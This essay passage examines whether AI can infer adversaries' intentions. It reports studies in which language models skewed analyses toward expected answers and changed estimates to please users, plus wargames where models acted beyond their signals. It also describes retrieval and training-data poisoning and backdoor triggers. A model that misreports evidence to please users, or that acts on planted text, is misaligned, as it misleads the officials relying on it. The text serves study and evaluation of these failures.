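The observer, however, learned the truth after every trip, which a government watching a foreign army seldom does. The government's adversary also chooses what the government can learn from, as Egypt did with its 22 call-ups before the 1973 war. The feedback the deceiver received is more realistic, since governments often reveal what they believe by how they react, for example by mobilising against a bluff.

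An adversary can also act in ways that give a learner no evidence of which option it will choose. Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment in which drones scouted ahead of a ground force, flying over the road it would use and every other road that could carry military traffic. The defender could see all the flights but still had to choose among several equally probable routes.

### Making an attacker show his hand

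An observer can use deception to learn an adversary's intentions. In 1942, a false report of a water shortage at Midway led the enemy to reveal its target, and computer defenders now use the same idea. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on fake files and machines, most of it aimed at misleading intruders into acting against their own interests. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) instead uses such fakes to discover what an intruder wants.

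Their defender controlled a decoy computer and faced one of three types of attacker. The first wanted to steal private data, the second to alter important data, and the third to gain a lasting foothold. The attackers' early moves look much alike in a computer's activity logs. The defender's program kept a probability for each type and chose its next move partly to tell the types apart. For example, if it planted a file that only a data thief would want, the attacker's response was much better evidence of his type than his earlier searches.

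In 30 simulated intrusions, the program kept the attacker engaged for an average of 5.9 steps. A defender who only watched averaged 4.3. One who put out every decoy at the start averaged 3.3, because attackers who found data they did not expect became suspicious and left. The program often identified the attacker's type with near certainty within six steps. A test on real computers also gave good results, though the activity logs were harder to interpret.

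These attackers were programs that followed the best plan according to the researchers' own model, so the defender understood them unusually well. When the defender believed that the attacker thought there was even a 10 per cent chance of decoys, the attacker often left quickly. Probing worked because the attacker did not suspect it.

For states, a probe can also be dangerous. A defender who plants a file on a decoy computer risks little, but a government that moves troops to see how its rival responds may frighten the rival into preparing for war. The government would then be observing preparations it had caused. The false message about Midway's water supply was a safe test because it threatened nobody.

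### Corrupting what the model sees

All the observers so far received accurate data about misleading behaviour, but a deceiver can also falsify the data. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls a night in January 2025 at a command post in Pokrovsk, eastern Ukraine, when the first job was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argues that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy.

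Physical decoys remain effective. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each of which cost far more than a copy. Image-recognition programs can also be fooled by changes that would not fool a person. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a program misread it in about 85 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the program, which an adversary may not have.

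An adversary can plant false text more easily than decoy tanks. Many language models answer questions using documents that a search program retrieves. Wei Zou and colleagues reported in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) that adding five texts per question to a collection of millions made models give the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. If an intelligence service uses such a system to search foreign news and social media, its adversary can add texts to those sources.

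An adversary might also plant text where a model will learn from it. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault that made it produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This fault was harmless, and the researchers did not test whether so few documents could change a model's judgement about, say, a government's plans.

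Evidence is mixed on how well such planting works outside the laboratory. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network that had published 3.6 million articles the year before. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading or came from someone posing as a propagandist, which explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly cited Pravda on subjects that better sources had hardly covered.

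That explanation is less reassuring for intelligence analysts than for ordinary users. Few good sources are likely to cover unusual activity near a remote garrison town, and the adversary can publish as much about it as he likes.

### Catching lies in conversation

A program that could recognise lies would show whether a leader who denies planning an attack is telling the truth, without evidence about his military forces. People are poor at recognising lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled hundreds of experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

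Machines have done somewhat better on written statements. Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere (2021) collected 1,640 true and false accounts of what people intended to do in the near future. A machine learning program sorted them correctly 69 per cent of the time. When human judges could overrule the program, accuracy fell to chance, apparently because people tend to assume that others are telling the truth.

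A model trained to detect one kind of lie may fail to detect another. Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to detect lies about opinions, memories and intentions. It did well on the kinds of lies it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped to about chance on a kind left out of training. No government has a large enough collection of its rival's true and false statements about war to train such a model.

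Untrained language models can also be badly biased towards calling people liars. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which AI systems judged whether people were lying. In one setting the systems identified about 86 per cent of the lies but only 20 per cent of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is an accuracy of 53 per cent, about the same as people's. Newer models may well do better, but their average accuracy could hide the same bias.

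The board game Diplomacy is a closer match for international politics. Seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise one thing and do another. Denis Peskov and colleagues (2020) asked players to mark each message they sent as true or false and each message they received as believable or not. About one in twenty of the 17,289 messages they collected was a lie. A program that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players detected lies nearly as well as the players did, but neither did very well.

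Lies in the game are so rare that most accusations would be false, as with alarms about war. If a detector correctly identified 69 per cent of lies and 69 per cent of truths, only about one in ten of its accusations would be correct.

Programs have done better when they estimate what a speaker stands to gain. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) had a program calculate what each proposal in Diplomacy would be worth to both sides and flag offers that seemed too good to be true. It was correct much more often than a language model, which flagged many honest messages. Meta's Cicero (2022), a program that plays Diplomacy, predicted other players' moves from their messages but also assumed that they would tend to act in their own interests. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

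This is a real success at inferring intentions from talk and behaviour, against people who were trying to mislead. The conditions were favourable, because the board shows every army, the rules define exactly what each one can do, and every player wants to win. A program can calculate what a promise is worth to a foreign ruler only if it knows what he wants, and that is much of what an analyst is trying to find out.

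The most accurate lie detectors use the speaker's internal activity rather than its words. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple program to recognise the activity inside a language model that accompanied deceptive answers. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the program caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. No one can do this to a foreign minister, and even if someone could, the minister might be telling the truth as he knew it. Japan's ambassadors in Washington did not know about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so even a perfect lie detector would not have exposed it.

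### Whether AI helps the hider or the finder

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, think that AI will help the side hiding something more than the side looking for it. They reason that an army has complete data about its own forces and can use them to train a program that designs convincing fakes, while its opponent has to train a detector on incomplete data, some of which the army has faked. The hiding side can also fill the battlefield with signals that neither people nor machines can interpret, which would keep expensive sensors from providing useful information.

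Geist and Blumenthal add that deception used to be rare for practical reasons. Planners improvised it, it took troops and equipment away from the fighting, and commanders hesitated to risk it because a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none. Software could make the planning more systematic. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to make governments more nervous, because none could be sure what the others were hiding, but they do not expect it to favour either attackers or defenders.

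The opposing view, which they quote from an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, is that the world "is becoming one giant sensor" in which hiding will be far more difficult, if not impossible. The reasoning is that a decoy must fool each additional kind of sensor. Suppose a decoy tank fools cameras, radar, heat sensors and radio interception 70 per cent of the time each. If the tests are independent, it will fool all four only 24 per cent of the time. To do better, it needs a metal hull, a warm engine and a crew that talks on the radio, and it soon costs almost as much as a tank.

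Recent military accounts describe both benefits and risks of AI. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports American officials' concern that AI will make the information environment even less transparent. According to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same article, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, said that AI can merge thousands of sources into one picture and update it by the minute. He credited AI models with helping to rescue the pilot of an F-15 shot down behind enemy lines. He also said that deepfakes, realistic forgeries of voices and faces, could cast doubt on any data, and that pranksters had used AI on his headquarters.

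The finders' argument is convincing about capabilities. But Russia did not need to hide its tanks before it invaded Ukraine, because it could say they were on an exercise. The tanks were real and would have passed every test any sensor could apply. More sensors make it more expensive to fake an army, but not much harder to lie about what a real army is for.

Deception can still succeed under constant observation. In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region, even though drones from both sides watched the front day and night. This is only one case, so it cannot show which side AI favours overall.

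### From a grid to a government

The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to states. A recognition program's 90 per cent failure rate depends on which three goals the researchers chose and how far apart they were, so it would differ on other problems. The principle behind the lorry example is more applicable, since an army, like a lorry driver, can deceive best when an innocent goal requires almost the same preparations as the real one.

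The drawbacks of deception are harder to generalize from a grid to a government. A deceptive agent in a grid has to travel farther, but a deceptive government also confuses its own side. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, studied an agent that has to hide its goal from a rival while making it clear to a friend. In their example, there are four packages, two from each of two factories, and a lorry must deliver two of them. The friend can scan barcodes to learn which factory a package came from, but the rival cannot. If the lorry loads both packages from the same factory, the friend knows which two it is delivering, while the rival cannot rule out any of the six possible pairs.

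The trick works only if the planner knows what each observer can detect and already knows. A government seldom knows this about a rival's intelligence service, which makes the rival harder to deceive. Russia's cover story was adequate against satellites, but it did not account for American access to its leaders' plans. Russia also failed to tell many of its own units that they were going to war until shortly before they crossed the border, which left them badly prepared.

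Computer experiments also end when the agent reaches its goal, which reveals what the goal was. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders to expect the invasion of France near Calais. The deception continued after the landings in Normandy on 6 June, and for weeks the Germans kept strong forces near Calais because they thought Normandy might be a diversion. In that case the last deceptive point came well after the attack had begun.

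## How language models weigh ambiguous evidence

The Allies found it easier to deceive the Germans in 1944 because German commanders already thought Calais the most likely place for a landing. Language models appeal to some officials partly because a machine seems to have no such expectations. Elbaum and Panter (2025) write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the models "can generate ideas without human bias or emotion", but they list interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue instead in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI would amplify people's cognitive blind spots in a nuclear crisis. Researchers have begun to test such claims with invented data, where they know the right answer, and with simulated crises, where they can compare what each side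 announced with what it did.

### One set of numbers under three names

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical data under different names to see whether their conclusions would change. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They could read the files, write code and choose their own methods, but could not search the web. The data covered medicine, elections and war, with ten versions and three sets of names for each subject. Each agent ran five times on every combination, for a total of 1,800 runs, 600 of them about war.

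The question about war was whether an attacker would achieve decisive success against an island in 2028, meaning that it would secure its main objectives and hold them despite any outside help that arrived in time. The agents had 843 invented records: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 runs of a military simulation. The attacker and the island were China and Taiwan in one set of files, "State A" and "State B" in another, and Turkey and Cyprus in the last. Yang built the data so that the true probability of success was always 58 per cent. But the estimates in the records fell on both sides of 50 per cent, so the answer depended on choices such as how much to trust each source and whether to prefer confident experts or those who knew the subject well.

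Beforehand, Yang had each agent pick the more likely of two possible outcomes, 162 times for each subject, with varied wording and order. All four agents rated a Turkish victory over Cyprus more likely than a Chinese victory over Taiwan. Three ranked the unnamed states in between, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them last.

The agents' analyses of the data mostly ranked the attackers in the same order, with Turkey most likely to succeed, the unnamed attacker next, and China least likely. The agents also answered "yes", meaning the attacker would probably succeed, most often when it was Turkey. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, since its yes-or-no answers stayed largely the same under every name. The right answer was yes each time, so the name "China" made the other agents more likely to be wrong.

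Yang asked whether an attack would succeed, not whether the attacker intended one. The questions are connected because a government that expects to win has more reason to attack. French analysts doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine partly because they thought conquest would cost too much, and an agent that underestimates China's chances of winning might make a similar mistake about its intentions. But the experiment did not test whether agents infer intentions from the chances of success, and an agent's starting belief about China's intentions might be very different from its belief about China's strength.

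### When relying on a prior is sound

An analyst would do worse by ignoring that Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974, or that the United States might help to defend Taiwan. Suppose some evidence is 1.5 times as probable if an attack would succeed as if it would fail. An analyst who initially thinks the attack has a 70 per cent chance of success should raise that to 78 per cent, and one who starts at 30 per cent should raise it to 39. The first will report that the attack would probably succeed and the second that it would probably fail, though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

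The second answer misleads a user who takes it as a description of the file. A minister with no view, who starts at 50 per cent, should move to 60 on this evidence. If an agent tells her 39 and she assumes that it also started from 50, she will think the evidence points to failure when it points to success. Yang has this kind of user in mind. People often delegate an analysis to learn what a particular body of evidence shows, and the agent's starting belief is not in the record. Even a user who knows that the agent has a prior may guess it wrongly.

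An agent can also count some evidence twice. Yang's records already included the strength and timing of outside support, so an agent that used them shouldn't then lower its estimate just because America might help Taiwan. A good prior can also go out of date. The Israeli "conception" described Egyptian thinking fairly well until Sadat changed his plans, and a language model's general knowledge doesn't cover events after its training text was written.

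An agency could reduce these problems by having the agent state a probability before it opens the file, then report separately how much the file changed that probability. The minister could then substitute her own initial probability.

### Analyses that lead to the expected answer

A model can legitimately combine a prior with evidence, but it should not choose a method because it gives the expected result. Yang looked for this kind of method selection in the medical experiment, where agents had to decide from 20,000 invented patient records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. In the files, the exposure was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use or "Exposure X". All the agents initially believed that alcohol was the most likely of these to cause the cancer and vaccination the least likely.

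In one version of the data, the exposure caused cancer. An agent would find this if it adjusted for differences between patients before the exposure. If it made the mistake of also adjusting for doctors' visits and medicines recorded afterwards, the estimated harm would shrink or vanish. In the other version, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake would make it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer.

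| Agent | Harmful exposure: called alcohol | Harmful exposure: called vaccine | Harmless exposure: called alcohol | Harmless exposure: called vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude, Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often when it hid a vaccine's harm. Gemini and GLM also made it more often when it created a false appearance of harm from alcohol. If the cause were only a belief that later doctors' visits mean something different for vaccinated people, an agent's preference would have been in the same direction in both versions. Claude also kept working longer when the correct analysis gave the unexpected answer. After reaching the correct answer, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands when the harmful exposure was a vaccine and 1.1 when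 it was alcohol.

Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and found weaker evidence in the tasks on elections and war. So the names changed the agents' answers about Taiwan, but it is much less clear that the agents skewed their analysis to reach those answers.

Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. When the exposure was harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly reported harm in 26 per cent of runs for the vaccine, 40 per cent for Exposure X and 32 per cent for alcohol.

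Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2 recognise the harmful vaccine. It did so in 12 per cent of runs at first, in 28 per cent when the prompt specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and in 46 per cent when the files also made clear which measurements came later. It recognised harm from alcohol every time, so a large gap remained. An intelligence officer can seldom give such clear instructions, because she does not know in advance which reports the adversary planted.

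### Pressure from the person asking

Intelligence officers often know which answer their superiors want, as the KGB's London office did in 1984. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how fourteen models respond when told which answer the user wants. They invented five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in three others. One prompt asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and in a third the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, but Google's answered 15 times because of the cost.

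The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates most under pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to find no rise. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The pattern also appeared when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

They suggest that the same skill may explain both results. A model that sees many defensible ways to analyse the data has more chances to find the right one, but also to find one that pleases the user. Training may strengthen the tendency to please, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

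Another explanation is that the better models understood the request better. "I want to show" can mean "help me make my case", and a lawyer's assistant given that instruction would look for helpful evidence. Even so, an honest assistant would not change the estimate itself. The stability measure is also weak because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt will appear stable. With fourteen models, the trade-off is a tendency rather than a rule.

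The result matters for intelligence work because requests often include the conclusion the requester hopes for. An officer who asks for evidence that a build-up is an exercise may get a good case for an exercise. She can test for this by asking for evidence of an attack in a separate session. If the model's probability favors the requested conclusion both times, its answer is not based on the reports.

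### Looking for contrary evidence

Yang's agents had all their evidence at the start, but an analyst must also decide what to look for next. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a classic test of this in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, then let them propose other sets of three and said whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that it fits and learn little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess was too narrow. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt.

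In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a larger version of the task, with 45 turns to find each rule. Without special instructions, every model proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than sets that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and models that tried harder to contradict their own guesses tended to do better. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering found more rules, but were no more likely to look for contradictions.

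Two instructions borrowed from psychology helped the six models that reasoned in writing, raising their average success from 42 to 56 per cent. The first was to pick a property of the model's last set and try the opposite. The second was to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. For the other five models, the first instruction helped slightly and the second did slight harm.

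Jhaveri and colleagues then trained some models on examples of the better behaviour, so that they would not need the instruction. The improvement partly carried over to a different puzzle. The training also helped a small model correct itself when told that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, raising its final score on one set of problems from 33 to 60 per cent. A larger model's gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

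Seeking confirmation is not always a mistake. If an analyst believes that every call-up of reservists leads to war, she should examine call-ups, because one that ended peacefully would disprove her belief. Wason's game also has the advantage over intelligence work that the experimenter always answers truthfully.

Analysis of competing hypotheses was meant to correct the same habit in human analysts. Models seem to recognise the habit fairly easily when it appears in a short scenario. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models with multiple-choice questions about eight human biases and collected 2.8 million answers. One question about confirmation bias described a patient who assumes he has flu, hears from a doctor that it might be a throat infection, and must choose a medicine. On average, the models avoided the biased answer to questions about confirmation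 bias nearly nine times in ten. The two studies used mostly different models, but the contrast suggests that choosing what to test is harder than spotting a bias that someone else has written into a question.

Across all eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for a very small Qwen model. These figures do not measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because psychologists wrote every question to elicit a bias. Some of the scoring is also too strict. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and the "unbiased" answer is that either could be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about a person's job, so by Bayes' rule the one in dress trousers is more likely to be the therapist.

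The bias most relevant to inferring an adversary's intentions is overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and neglect the circumstances. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made this one worse. The models gave the biased answer 33 per cent of the time with the barest prompts and 48 per cent of the time with one of the more detailed ones. A long file on a foreign leader's temperament might therefore make a model more likely to attribute a decision to his temperament when his generals forced it on him.

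### Predicting an opponent's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led imaginary nuclear powers through 21 crises totalling 329 turns. They played only against one another and copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (−95 points) to strategic nuclear war (1,000 points), but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, not the point values.

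| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Average direction of error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 55 too high | 8% |

Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the ladder makes their forecasts look better than they are. Twelve of its rungs, from a return to pre-crisis positions to all-out conventional war, lie between 0 and 100. A forecast of border raids, at 50, would be within 50 points of all twelve, so it would count as close even if the opponent mobilised its whole army. A fairer test would compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

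The worst failures came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. In games with a fixed last turn, it won 75 per cent, often by escalating suddenly near the end. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won.

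Gemini made a similar error in a 20-turn game. It expected GPT-5.2 to keep to conventional weapons, citing GPT-5.2's record of signalling stronger action than it took, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes. The game's rule for random accidents then turned the strikes into full nuclear war, but the forecast was already badly wrong. Gemini had treated past restraint as evidence of future restraint, as Israeli analysts did with Egypt's call-ups.

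GPT-5.2 may not have planned any of this in advance. If it decided only as the deadline approached, its earlier moves contained no sign of that decision. The deadline was the best clue, because both sides could see it coming and a player about to lose has little reason to hold back.

### Bluffs, threats and projection

GPT-5.2 and Claude acted within 50 points of what they had signalled in about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Payne describes Claude as an especially cunning deceiver. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time on the low rungs, but it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its actions on the middle rungs and 60 per cent on the high ones. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could see its recent signals and actions.

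The percentages are less damning than they look, because they group turns by the action Claude took. Any player that occasionally goes further than it announced will show most of those gaps among its most extreme actions. An opponent needs to know how often a given announcement precedes something worse. Over all turns, Claude went further than its signal 18 per cent of the time and stopped short of it 11 per cent of the time. An opponent who believed Claude's signals would usually have been right, but would have been wrong on some of the turns that mattered most.

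GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's behaviour to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own reasoning on to Claude. Because it valued consistency, it did not consider that an opponent might deliberately go further than it had signalled. Gustafson and colleagues accused the French of the same mirror-imaging. The models' forecasts also fit Payne's explanation, since GPT-5.2, which was restrained, expected too little aggression, while Gemini, which was erratic and aggressive, expected too much.

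The errors also fit a simpler explanation. Much of the time, GPT-5.2 faced Claude and Gemini, which were more aggressive than it was, while Gemini often faced the less aggressive GPT-5.2. A model that expected moderate behaviour from every opponent would make errors in the same directions without projecting its own tendencies onto them. Having each model forecast the same recorded games, with the players' names removed, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

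In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even a symbolic one. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962, so an analyst who used such a model to stand in for a foreign government could badly misjudge how a crisis might end. The instructions may be part of the cause. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would lead allies to defect one after another, and in another, that the side that struck first would probably survive. League and Dawson (2026) also ran a game between two nuclear powers led by AI, and they argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of escalation in such games is still unknown.

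### Comparisons with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had taken part in four crisis exercises. Three were about international disputes (the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic), and one was about a wildfire. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

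The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models therefore predicted the students' choices little better than random guessing would have. Agreement was highest on the wildfire and lowest on the Arctic, where the players were rivals.

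The students were not experienced officials, and a model that disagreed with them may have made the better choice. But the results are relevant to proposals to use a model in place of a human adversary, because that model would need to make the choices people make, including their mistakes.

The models' explanations in these exercises focused on stability and cooperation and included little reasoning about opponents. Payne's models wrote about their opponents at length because his game required them to assess the other side and forecast its move before acting. A prompt can evidently make a model consider an adversary's plans, but the model may still misjudge them, as Payne's results show.

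Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, readily changed their decisions when the scenario was reworded, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last finding matters most for inferring intentions, but the models were older, and Payne's own models described their rivals in distinct and largely accurate terms.

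In *Position*, Matlin (2026) objects to open-ended wargames of this kind because a language model may determine both a player's move and its outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that a blockade would make an enemy surrender, it can choose the blockade and then generate the surrender as the outcome. Matlin argues that such games should not inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that for now they should be used to find faults in the models.

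### What newer models and better prompts have changed

The effect of names on conclusions can shrink. Yang found that GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule of analysis whether or not the intermediate results agreed with its starting beliefs. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer biased answers, though the gains were smaller above about 32 billion parameters. They also found that models trained to reason step by step were less affected by how a question framed the same facts. Most of the models in that survey and in the number game were much less capable than those available by late 2026, so current models probably make fewer errors.

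GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the fourteen models that analysed the hospital data, so it might ignore a change of names but still yield to a user's wishes. Among those fourteen, the models that were better at analysis tended to resist pressure less, so there is little reason to expect more capable models to stop yielding without training aimed at the problem.

A prompt that corrects one error can cause another. Elbaum and Panter had a small model from the French firm Mistral play all eight countries in a simulated crisis. When they told it to write private notes on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Such a prompt may be useful when a model is advising its own government, but when the model is playing the enemy, the prompt makes the enemy look more peaceful without adding any evidence about it. A user could easily mistake the result for a forecast.

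Using several models does not solve the problem either, because all four of Yang's agents started with the same doubtful assessment of China's chances against Taiwan.

The claim that models have no human bias is therefore wrong, but these experiments do not show that models are more biased than analysts, because Yang and Allen and Peterson tested no people on the same files. One clear advantage of a model is that its user can measure its bias. An agency can run the same file fifty times with the names changed and see how much the answer changes, but an analyst will remember the file after one reading.

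Removing names as a check works best on tables of numbers. Much of the evidence about intentions consists of speeches, cables and conversations, which may still reveal who is involved after the names are removed. For example, a model will still recognise Taiwan in a description of an island democracy claimed by a much larger power 160 kilometres away.
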